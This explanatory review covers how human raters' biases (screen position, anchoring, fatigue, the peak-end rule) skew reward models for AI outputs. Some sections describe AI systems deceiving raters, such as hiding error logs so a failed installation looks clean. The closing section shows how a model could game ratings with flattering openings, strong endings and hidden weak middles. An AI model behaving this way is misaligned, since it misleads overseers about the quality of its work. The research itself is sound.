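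A polished ending could have a similar effect on raters who reach it, because they often score the output right after reading it. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) offers limited support. When people ranked AI responses by how much they trusted them, they preferred a justification after the answer to one before it. But when they rated responses one at a time, adding a justification made no clear difference to trust. Neither experiment tested whether polishing only the opening or ending of a long report raises its accuracy score, so that remains a plausible guess.

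## Side-by-side position, carry-over and fatigue

A rating can also depend on where the output appears on the screen, what the rater judged just before it, and how long the rater has been working. Researchers can study these influences by showing the same output in another place or at another time. Screen position has only a small measured effect on human raters. Working through a long queue can lower scores, but there is little evidence on how fatigue affects ratings of AI outputs.

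### Position on the screen

The best test of position bias in people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four chatbots in side-by-side panels and then ranked them. The researchers randomised which model appeared in which panel, so without position bias each panel would have held the favourite about 25% of the time. The first three panels held it 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% of the time, and the last panel 28.6%. Only the last panel's advantage was statistically significant.

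The odds of a model being ranked best were 1.19 times as high in the last panel as in the first. If two equally good models were compared, the one in the last panel would win about 54% of the time. In the same experiment, every extra 100 characters that a model wrote over the whole conversation was associated with odds 1.15 times as high, so moving a model from the first panel to the last made about as much difference as an extra sentence.

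*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, found a similar pattern. At least three people compared each pair of AI responses, and on average they preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences accounted for most of the gap, so position may mainly have affected close decisions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the response raters read later may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher score more often when helpfulness was rated separately, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for the first. These scores don't show which explanation is right, because raters gave them with both responses in front of them.

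*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its pairwise comparisons with the two responses swapped. Human judgments were over 90% consistent on average and favoured neither position.

AI judges can be much more sensitive to position than human raters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, when ties weren't allowed. Such figures are weak evidence about human raters.

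None of these projects tested human position bias with very long outputs. In *PRISM-X*, the chatbots' opening replies averaged roughly 260 to 355 characters, so people could easily look back and forth between them. Someone who reads two 20-page reports in a row might remember the second much better, or might skim it after tiring of the first. Better memory and fatigue would shift the position effect in opposite directions.

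### Adding display order to the formula

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for position, so it treats every choice as evidence of quality. Davidson and Beaver added one in 1977. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use the same term to correct AI judges, and it works equally well for people:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + a × b)))

Here r_A and r_B are the quality scores, as before. The variable a is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second. The bias b is positive for a rater who favours the first output, negative for one who favours the second, and zero for one with no position bias.

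The *HelpSteer2-Preference* figures suggest a realistic value for b. The second response won 53.3% of the tasks with a clear preference. If the first and second responses were equally good on average and position caused the whole gap, b would be about −0.13. The table shows how often A would win at that value.

| A's lead in quality score | No position bias | A appears first | A appears second |
|---|---|---|---|
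| 0 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Position matters most when the two outputs are about equally good. It then changes one output's chance of winning by more than six percentage points, compared with about one point when that output is far better.

The simplest way to measure b separately from quality is to show raters the same pair in both orders. Suppose A wins 70.5% of the time when it appears first and 75.6% when it appears second. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which gives 0.87 and 1.13. Their average, 1.00, is A's lead in quality. Half the difference between them, 0.13, is the size of the position effect, and b is negative because A did better when it appeared second.

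Cai and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes estimate b even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%, and the preferred output is always shown first. Quality scores alone can't represent this cycle, but equal scores and a b of about 0.41 explain it exactly.

Much preference data contains neither repeated pairs nor cycles. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has two responses to each prompt, shown in one order, so a win for the second response could reflect its quality or its position. If researchers randomise the order, they can still estimate the average bias, because over many tasks neither position will hold better responses on average. Without randomisation, they cannot separate the effects of quality and position, which was also the problem for Wang and colleagues.

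### Anchoring and contrast

Earlier items in a session can shift a rating toward their own scores or away from them. In anchoring, people start from a reference value and don't adjust far enough from it. In a contrast effect, an item seems worse after a good one and better after a poor one. Suppose a rater has just given an excellent report a 9, and the next report deserves a 6. Anchoring might raise its score to 7, and contrast might lower it to 5. If half the raters anchor and half contrast, the average will still be 6, although every score is wrong.

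Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested anchoring with 77 crowdworkers. The workers rated the readability and coherence of replies from three chatbots in 50 conversations, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a standard reply to each conversation, with its readability and coherence both set at 100. Some workers rated readability and coherence on one screen, and others on separate screens.

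Workers who saw the standard gave higher ratings. With both questions on one screen, the average rating was 72.94 with the standard and 58.92 without it. With separate screens, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25. The standard also generally made workers more consistent with each other. With separate screens, consistency (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence ratings, but fell slightly from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability ratings.

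Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may cause this consistency, in which case the workers may have agreed more only because they started from the same number. However, the higher ratings aren't clearly a mistake. A rating of 59 means little on a scale without limits, and workers could use the standard to see what 100 was supposed to mean. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the number or the accompanying reply caused the effect.

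The anchor was always 100, so the experiment doesn't show that rating one reply affects the rating of the next. It does make the carry-over that Smith and colleagues warned about more plausible, because a rating that someone has just given could act as an anchor, like the 100 on the screen.

### Evidence from grading

Teachers grading a pile of essays do a similar job to raters scoring a queue of reports. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied eight years of human grading at a large US university using the Canvas teaching software. They excluded cases such as pass/fail assignments and attendance marks, which left about 10 million grades. They compared each score with others on the same assignment and accounted for differences between graders and for students' backgrounds and previous grades.

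Assignments that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen early assignment would outscore a randomly chosen late one about 56% of the time. The effect is small for any one student but consistent in direction.

Canvas normally sorts assignments by surname, so students near the end of the alphabet are usually graded late. Pei and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the grading order had little relation to surnames, and found that late assignments still scored lower. They also found that when graders worked backward from Z to A, students with early surnames scored lower. This reversal is good evidence that the order of grading caused the gap. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a small surname gap of 0.6 points out of 100.

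Graders' comments also became more negative and less polite later in the queue, even for assignments with the same score. Students whose work was graded late were more likely to ask for a new grade, which Pei and colleagues interpret as a decline in grading quality. This last finding is less secure because they measured order by when a grader last changed the grade. A complaint that led to a correction would therefore make an early assignment count as a late one.

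The researchers list fatigue and contrast among the possible causes, but their data can't separate them. Simple contrast poorly explains a steady fall in scores, because good and bad assignments precede a typical one about equally often throughout the queue. Graders may have become tired and irritable, or they may have learned to spot common mistakes. If they were learning, the early scores were too generous and the later ones more accurate. Some smaller studies that Pei and colleagues cite found no consistent relation between order and scores.

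Raters who score AI outputs one at a time could become harsher in the same way. Pairwise comparisons offer some protection, because a rater who has become a point harsher will usually take a point off both outputs. This protection disappears when developers build pairs from separate scores. If the rater scored one output at 9 a.m. and the other at 4 p.m., part of the difference between the scores may come from the time of day.

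### How often raters contradict themselves

Even rested raters are inconsistent, so a changed answer is not enough to show fatigue. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a baseline from people judging current AI models. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of them (68.0%).

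People who had called a response "much better" chose the same side 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The overall figure is also uncertain and would be a little higher if participants could not rate a pair "about the same".

A simple calculation shows how much random error this represents. Suppose each person has a stable preference for one response in every pair and reports it correctly with probability p. They will choose the same side twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so:

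p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, so raters who contradict themselves in about a third of comparisons may be reporting their real preference four times out of five.

Raters can contradict themselves within minutes, even without a three-day wait. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked the four chatbots and scored each from 0 to 100 in the same sitting. Kirk and colleagues report that the two methods produced the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 68.0%, because chance agreement with four chatbots would be 25%.

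The raters in *PARIKSHA* were much more consistent, even with the responses swapped, perhaps because their pairs differed more clearly in quality. A project that wants to detect fatigue therefore needs its own baseline, ideally from the same raters repeating some comparisons early in the session and others late.

### Signs of fatigue

The clearest record of ratings getting worse over time comes from labeling tweets, a much shorter task than judging an AI report. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

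The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the trend was clear for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the students were labelling automatically.

Longer runs could also result from a change in the mix of labels, because expected run length depends on how often each label occurs. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. A random sequence with these proportions would have an average run of about 1.6, which is close to what the students produced. If later batches contained fewer positive tweets, runs would have grown without any loss of attention.

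Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. Tweets that all three students agreed on took about as long as those they disagreed on. In Santhanam and colleagues' experiment, faster workers were more consistent with each other than slower ones, though the groups were small. Speed alone is therefore a poor way to detect tired or careless raters.

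The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Later batches were more spread out, and two of them overlapped with deadlines or preparation for the end of the semester, so university work may have distracted the students more than the labelling tired them. The students may also have been working side by side when they labelled the same tweet within a minute, and any discussion would have raised early agreement.

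Readers of AI-written stories reported less trouble with fatigue. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read 60 pairs of stories, each 400 to 600 words long, and answered six questions about every pair. Their pace stayed steady, and four reported no fatigue afterwards. Of the three who felt tired, one thought it would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

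This is weak evidence that fatigue had no effect. The typical pair took 5.2 minutes, so the whole job took about five hours, which the students could spread over a week. A person rating reports all day would have less time to recover. People may also not notice how fatigue affects them, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't notice the halo effect. And two readers chose the same story only 53.8% of the time on average, barely more than chance, so fatigue could hardly have lowered agreement further.

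### Random mistakes and shortcuts

A tired rater might make more random mistakes in choosing the better output, or might rely on features that are quick to judge, such as length, headings or the opening paragraph. Random mistakes tend to average out over many ratings, but these shortcuts consistently bias ratings towards the same kinds of output.

Suppose a rested rater chooses the better of two responses 80% of the time, as in the calculation above. When tired, the rater stops judging properly in 30% of comparisons and either guesses or picks the longer response. The longer response is better in half of the pairs. The last column shows how often two raters of the same type would choose the same response.

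| Rater | Right when longer is better | Right when longer is worse | Right overall | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Tired, guesses | 71% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Tired, picks the longer | 86% | 56% | 71% | 63% |

A tired rater who guesses and one who takes a shortcut can be right equally often, so overall accuracy can't show which of the two a rater is doing. High agreement between raters can also mislead, because raters who take the same shortcut agree more often than raters who guess. If the longer response were better in half the pairs, raters who always chose it would agree every time but be right only half the time.

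Random mistakes could explain the falling agreement on Setswana tweets, but so could the students' changing schedules. The Canvas grades moved in one direction, so random mistakes alone can't explain them. Those grades show that graders became harsher, but not that they relied more on length or format.

None of these studies shows that tired raters of AI outputs take more shortcuts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote between chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It doesn't measure this behaviour or link it to fatigue. Raters already skip more text towards the end of a response, so if fatigue made them skip even more, the opening would have more influence on their judgements.

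Existing projects could check their data for whether raters' preference for longer responses grows from the first pair to the last. The tasks should have come in random order, as they did for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, so that later pairs are no different from earlier ones on average. Growth could come from fatigue or from a habit that raters develop with practice. A long break would help to separate the two, since it should weaken a preference due to fatigue but not one due to habit.

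## What a reward model learns from skewed ratings

Random mistakes tend to average out over many ratings, but a skew that raters share stays in the data, so the reward model learns it as part of what makes an output good.

### Random errors and shared skews

In the section on the peak-end rule, response A is steady, with a mean segment score of 6.0, while response B is uneven, with a mean of 5.6 but a peak-end score of 8.5. Suppose a one-point lead in a rater's private score equals one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters go by the mean, B trails by 0.4 and they prefer it about 40% of the time. If they go by the peak and the end, B leads by 2.5 and they prefer it about 92% of the time.

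The table adds two cases in between. The last column gives the lead a reward model would learn from a very large number of comparisons.

| How raters choose | B preferred | B's learned lead |
|---|---|---|
| By the mean | 40% | −0.40 |
| By the mean, with a random 20% of labels reversed | 44% | −0.24 |
| 70% by the mean, 30% by the peak-end score | 62% | 0.47 |
| By the peak-end score | 92% | 2.50 |

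Random mistakes shrink A's lead but leave A ahead. If 20% of labels are reversed, B would win a majority by luck about one time in ten with 100 comparisons, and less than once in ten thousand with 1,000. In the last two rows, more comparisons only make the developer more certain that B is better.

Developers rarely collect 1,000 ratings of one pair of reports, but a reward model combines ratings from many pairs that share a feature, such as one report having a stronger ending. Across these pairs, random errors average out, while a shared preference for strong endings accumulates.

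If some raters judge entirely by the peak and the end and the rest judge by the mean, B wins most comparisons once the first group makes up about 19% of raters.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that extra data can make up for random errors. The study trained simulated robots on comparisons from a program that knew the true reward and took the place of the rater. When the program gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, doubling the comparisons from 500 to 1,000 raised a walking robot's score from 493 to 741. For a robot arm that had to press a button, doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the success rate from 39% to 80%.

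Averaging may not explain all of this improvement, because the method also ignores or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. This filter is unlikely to remove a skew that most raters share, because the skewed labels are consistent with one another. It might even discard the labels of a careful minority of raters.

### Adding up steps or scoring the whole response

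In robotics, a reward model commonly gives each moment of a robot's behaviour its own reward and adds the rewards up. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares the totals for two stretches of behaviour. Reward models for language usually give a whole response one score. The two kinds of model learn different things from raters whose overall judgment isn't the sum of their judgments of each part.

Suppose raters who follow the peak-end rule compare three uneven responses, each equally often, with a steady one whose three segments all have a quality of 6.

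| Segment qualities | Peak-end score | Preferred to 6, 6, 6 | Lead learned from the whole response | Lead learned by adding up segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 4 | 6 | 50% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 4, 8, 4 | 6 | 50% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 4, 4, 8 | 8 | 88% | 2 | 0.52 |

A reward model that adds up segment scores gives the excellent segment the same reward wherever it appears, so it must give all three responses the same total. It fits the ratings best by matching the raters' average preference of 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.52. It therefore scores the response that ends well lower than the raters' preferences imply, and the other two higher. It also treats the extra credit that raters gave for the excellent segment's position as credit for its content.

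If this model received each segment's position as input, it could give the last segment more weight. It still couldn't represent the peak, because whether a segment is the peak depends on the other segments.

A model that scores the whole response can represent both parts of the peak-end rule, so it predicts the raters' choices better and reproduces their skew more completely. Developers who pick the reward model that best predicts new ratings from the same raters will tend to pick one that has learned the skew. For A and B, a reward model that ranked responses by their mean would mispredict 92% of the peak-end raters' choices.

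### A simulated rater who forgets the beginning

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how well robots learn from raters with various human failings. They used simulated raters, which they called teachers, to compare short clips of robot behaviour. A "myopic" teacher gave more weight to the end of each clip, as a person might after watching a video. It scored each clip by a weighted total of its rewards:

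R = γ^(H−1) × r₁ + γ^(H−2) × r₂ + … + r_H

Here r₁ is the true reward at the first step, r_H is the reward at the last of H steps, and γ is a discount that makes earlier steps count for less. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.9, and the myopic teacher always picked the clip with the higher R.

The clips in the walking tasks had 50 steps. The last ten carried about 65% of the weight ((1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)), compared with 20% under equal weighting, and the first ten carried about 1%. The reward model weighted all the steps equally when it added up their rewards, so it could not represent the 0.9 per-step discount.

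Despite this mismatch, the measured harm was small. Lee and colleagues report that two established training methods often did poorly when teachers made random errors, but they don't name the myopic teacher as a cause of poor performance. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with three methods, and the table below shows their results. Each cell lists the result for a perfect teacher first, then for the myopic one. Results are total scores for the walking tasks and percentages of successful attempts for the other two.

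| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877, 763 | 914, 882 | 959, 952 |
| Four-legged walking | 620, 623 | 683, 526 | 678, 688 |
| Pressing a button | 100, 99.8 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Using a hammer | 37, 48 | 67, 42 | 56, 71 |

The myopic teacher led to worse results in six of the twelve comparisons, better results in four and the same results in two. Each figure averages only five runs, and the hammer results varied widely between runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Random errors did far more damage. With 30% of labels reversed, PEBBLE scored 431 in the two-legged task and pressed the button only 22% of the time, even with extra comparisons.

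The skew did unusually little harm in these tasks, which may be why the results seem to contradict the idea that a shared skew is worse than random error. The robots received a reward at every step, and a robot that walks well usually keeps walking well for the next few seconds. If the reward stays constant within each clip, the myopic teacher always makes the same choice as a perfect one. If rewards instead varied independently from step to step and followed a bell curve, the myopic teacher would pick the wrong clip about 29% of the time.

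The harm could be even greater when quality changes partway through. Suppose one robot earns a reward of 1 for each of the first 40 steps and nothing for the last ten, while another earns nothing for the first 40 steps and 1 for each of the last ten. The myopic teacher prefers the second robot, even though the first earns four times as much.

The clips also came from longer runs, so the same kind of step could appear at the end of one clip and the beginning of another. Some of the extra weight on endings would therefore have averaged out. Raters usually see an AI report in full, with its conclusion always at the end, so a preference for strong endings would consistently favour the same kind of text. For both reasons, the robot experiments probably understate the harm that a similar skew could do in ratings of long reports.

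### Letting a reward depend on what came before

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, developed a way for step-by-step reward models to represent such effects. They gave the model a hidden state, a kind of running memory that it updates at every step. The reward for a step then depends on the step itself and on this memory:

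total = R(step 1, h₁) + R(step 2, h₂) + … + R(step T, h_T)

Here h₁ is the memory after the first step, and each later memory depends on the previous one and the current step. "Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on this history as well as the current step.

To reproduce the peak-end rule, the memory needs to hold only the best segment so far and the current peak-end score. Each segment's reward is the amount by which it changes that score. For response B, this gives:

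| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Peak-end score so far | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Reward | 8.0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rewards add up to 8.5, B's peak-end score. Segments 4 and 7 have the same quality, but segment 4 lowers B's score by half a point, while segment 7 lowers it by 2.5 points because it follows the excellent passage. A model without memory would have to give both segments the same reward.

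Early and colleagues tested their models on five simulated tasks in which the reward depended on earlier events. In one, an agent earned a reward for reaching a treasure only if it had already collected a key, but the model saw only the agent's position. The model had to learn from the total reward for each run. A model without a memory predicted these totals with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the design that did best overall. Agents trained on that design's rewards also came closest to matching agents that had the true rewards and hidden states.

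The researchers also swapped some labels at random in the four simpler tasks. On nearly every measure, the best design did as badly as the model without a memory did on perfect labels only when at least 30% of its labels were swapped. In these tasks, ignoring the history hurt performance about as much as a lot of random error.

The researchers suggest that their method could be applied to the peak-end rule. Their example is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and uses the learned bias to decide which moments of a trip deserve the most time and money. But none of the five tasks simulated this rule, and all the labels came from a program that reported exact totals. Human ratings are noisier and scarcer, and they usually take the form of choices. The experiments show that a reward model can learn effects of history from overall scores, but not that it would find a peak-end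 effect in real ratings.

### How much the first half of a response predicts

Reward models for language may already be learning to judge responses by their openings. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each training pair to the same fraction of their length, kept the original preference label, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They then tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows the overall results for four training datasets.

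| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Reward models trained on the first 40% to 50% of each response did about as well overall as those trained on the full text, and sometimes better. But accuracy on some types of task changed a lot. With Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%.

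Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets. Models produce text one word at a time, so an early mistake could affect everything after it, which might explain the pattern. Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences. The pattern remained, so it doesn't depend on AI-written text.

One possible reason is that raters decide from the opening. This is plausible because people in the reading experiments skipped more text towards the end of a response. If the label depends mainly on the first half, the second half adds little useful information and may add noise.

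Another possibility is that an opening is a good sample of the whole response. Qi and colleagues give the example of two answers to whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. One gets it right in the first sentence and the other gets it wrong, so even a reader who studied every word would choose the answer with the better opening.

The opening of a response can be informative even when it doesn't contain the answer. Suppose responses have ten segments each, and quality varies as much between responses as between segments of the same response. The average quality of the first five segments would then correlate at about 0.96 with the average of all ten. If perfectly attentive raters went by the mean, the first half would predict their labels almost as well as the full text.

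The second explanation alone can account for the results, so they are weak evidence that raters overweight openings. A more informative experiment would also train reward models on only the second half of each response. These models should do about as well as those trained on first halves if quality is spread evenly, but much worse if raters decide from the opening. A good first half may also cause a good second half, so the best evidence would come from edited pairs in which the response with the better opening is worse overall.

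A reward model could learn to rely on openings under either explanation. If the first half is usually enough to predict the label, training does little to make the model use the second half, and it may miss a serious error there. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value.

### Wrong labels that accuracy misses

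Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response a higher score. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well accuracy detects bad labels. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 preference data after reversing a random share of about 160,000 labels, but left the test labels unchanged.

With 10% of the labels reversed, the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although its preferred response changed in about 11% of the test pairs. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, which largely offset the changes that introduced them. Even with 30% reversed, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

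The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this because random errors shrink the gap between two scores long before they reverse it, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

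Random errors also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between its scores and response length in characters rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When labels carry less information about quality, an existing preference for length can have more influence on the scores.

Errors did more harm when they affected close decisions. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when a random 30% of labels were reversed. Reversing all the closest decisions is an extreme test, because careless raters would get about half of them right by luck. A skew shared by many raters could produce a result closer to this extreme by pushing many close decisions the same way, as it does for A and B.

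Accuracy is even less useful for finding a shared skew. Wu's test labels stayed the same, so accuracy on them could show at least some of the damage. In an ordinary project, the same raters label the training and test data, so both have the same skew, and a reward model that learns it will look more accurate.

Wu also ran an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu then used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, tell them they had chosen it, and ask them to explain why. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases (9%).

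The workers' explanations suggest that some of them remembered their choice. In 69 cases the explanation matched the response they had chosen, in 42 it matched the one on the screen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. In one of the 42, a worker had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

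The experiment suggests that many preferences between short responses are weak, and that raters' written reasons are poor evidence of what determined their choice. A developer who asked raters whether the ending had influenced them might get a sincere but wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a rating project records the original choice, and these workers could no longer see the other response when they explained theirs.

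### Raters who see only part of what happened

Ratings can also skew a reward model when raters judge sensibly from incomplete information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a reward model learns when raters see only part of an AI system's work. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the rater doesn't suspect this, a failed installation with a clean log will look better than one with a visible error.

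In their analysis, the rater considers what might have happened, judges how likely each possibility is, and averages the values of the possibilities:

apparent value = (belief in possibility 1 × its value) + (belief in possibility 2 × its value) + …

Raters' choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, standard training on unlimited comparisons rewards the apparent value. More comparisons can't correct the error, because raters who see the same things and hold the same beliefs make the same mistake.

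This analysis applies well to text that a rater skips. Suppose report C has six segments of quality 8 followed by four of quality 3, for a mean of 6, while every segment of report D has quality 7. A rater who stops after six segments and assumes the rest are similar will value C at 8 and D at 7, and choose C about 73% of the time. A rater who read everything and went by the mean would choose D about 73% of the time.

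The reward model receives both reports in full, but the last four segments had no effect on the labels it learns from, so it will learn that weak endings don't matter. Raters who stopped in the same place but expected the rest of a report to be worse would value both reports less, which wouldn't help unless they could tell which report had the weak ending.

Lang and colleagues also prove a result about the behaviour that such training favours. Suppose the system settles on behaviour that has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and the truly best behaviour doesn't have the highest apparent value. Then the system must make raters overestimate its work more than the truly best behaviour would, sacrifice true value to stop raters underestimating its work, or do both. The researchers call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

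The proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, including unlimited data and a single rater with fixed beliefs. The analysis also allows for an ideal rater who knows exactly how the system tends to behave and can judge its work correctly on average without seeing all of it. Raters of a new AI model don't have that knowledge.

### The same ratings fit different values

If a skew in the ratings is predictable, developers could try to model and subtract it. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in four small simulated cases, using a reward model that accounted for what the rater could see and believed. The standard method found the best behaviour in none of the four cases. The corrected method found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

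The correction can fail even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, because the ratings may not contain enough information. Suppose two ways of installing software produce identical logs, and the rater thinks each is equally likely. If the rater appears to value each method at 5, the true values could be 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. Both pairs average 5, so they produce the same ratings in every comparison. But under the second pair, the developer should want the system to use only the first method.

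With skewed ratings, the developer usually doesn't know the bias either. Suppose raters prefer B to A 92% of the time, which implies a lead of 2.5. At least three explanations fit:

| What raters would endorse | B's true lead | Bias towards B | Lead in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best average quality | −0.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Some extra value for a brilliant passage and a good ending | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
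| Only the best passage and the ending | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The last explanation is plausible. Someone who asks for ten company names may need only one good one, and would be right to prefer a list with one brilliant name and nine poor ones to a list of ten fairly good ones. But someone who asks for a safety inspection would want every part to be sound. If the ratings don't distinguish between these purposes, a developer can't tell how much of the 2.5 to remove.

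More ratings of the same kind also can't settle which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict those ratings equally well. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that values and the way people act on them can't be learned together without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough. For example, "raters want what they choose" is a very simple explanation, but it treats every bias as a value.

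A reward model like the one Early and colleagues built could predict peak-end ratings perfectly without settling the main question of whether an AI system should aim for the biased rating, by concentrating on the peak and the end, or for consistently good performance. They raise this question but leave it for others to answer.

To separate values from biases, developers need evidence beyond the original ratings, such as the earlier test of moving a harmless slip within a report. They could also show raters their own scores for each segment of A and B and ask whether they still prefer B. The first method assumes that the position of a harmless slip shouldn't matter, and the second assumes that people judge better after seeing their segment scores. Developers can defend these assumptions for a particular task, but they can't derive them from the original ratings.

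## Behaviours that skewed ratings could reward

A language model can learn to exploit a skew in its reward model without planning to or knowing how raters think. Each bias therefore predicts which parts of a long output will be good when the language model can't make every part good.

### Where extra effort pays

Suppose a draft has ten segments of quality 5, and the model can add four more points of quality. The table shows how much the overall score rises if the model puts all four points into one segment or spreads them evenly. In the third row, 10% of the remaining raters stop after each segment and average what they have read. In the last row, raters read everything, but each segment counts for 10% less than the one after it.

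| How raters judge | First segment | Fifth segment | Last segment | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Peak-end score | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Some stop early | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Later segments count for more | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

If raters follow the peak-end rule, a brilliant last segment raises the rating ten times as much as the same effort spread over the whole text. That effort is most effective in the opening when raters stop reading early. A flattering or confident opening could raise the rating even more through the halo effect, and flattery takes much less effort than analysis.

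The peak-end rule gives less reason to write a showpiece passage in the middle than to write a brilliant ending, because a brilliant ending counts as both the peak and the end. A separate showpiece helps mainly when the ending can't be brilliant. This may be common in reports, whose conclusions mostly repeat earlier findings.

A model can also save effort in the middle of an output. If the last segment has a quality of 9, lowering the second to ninth segments from 5 to 3 leaves the peak-end score unchanged. An invented court case in those segments could change the score, because it could become the peak. The rule therefore rewards weaknesses in the middle only if they are dull or well hidden.

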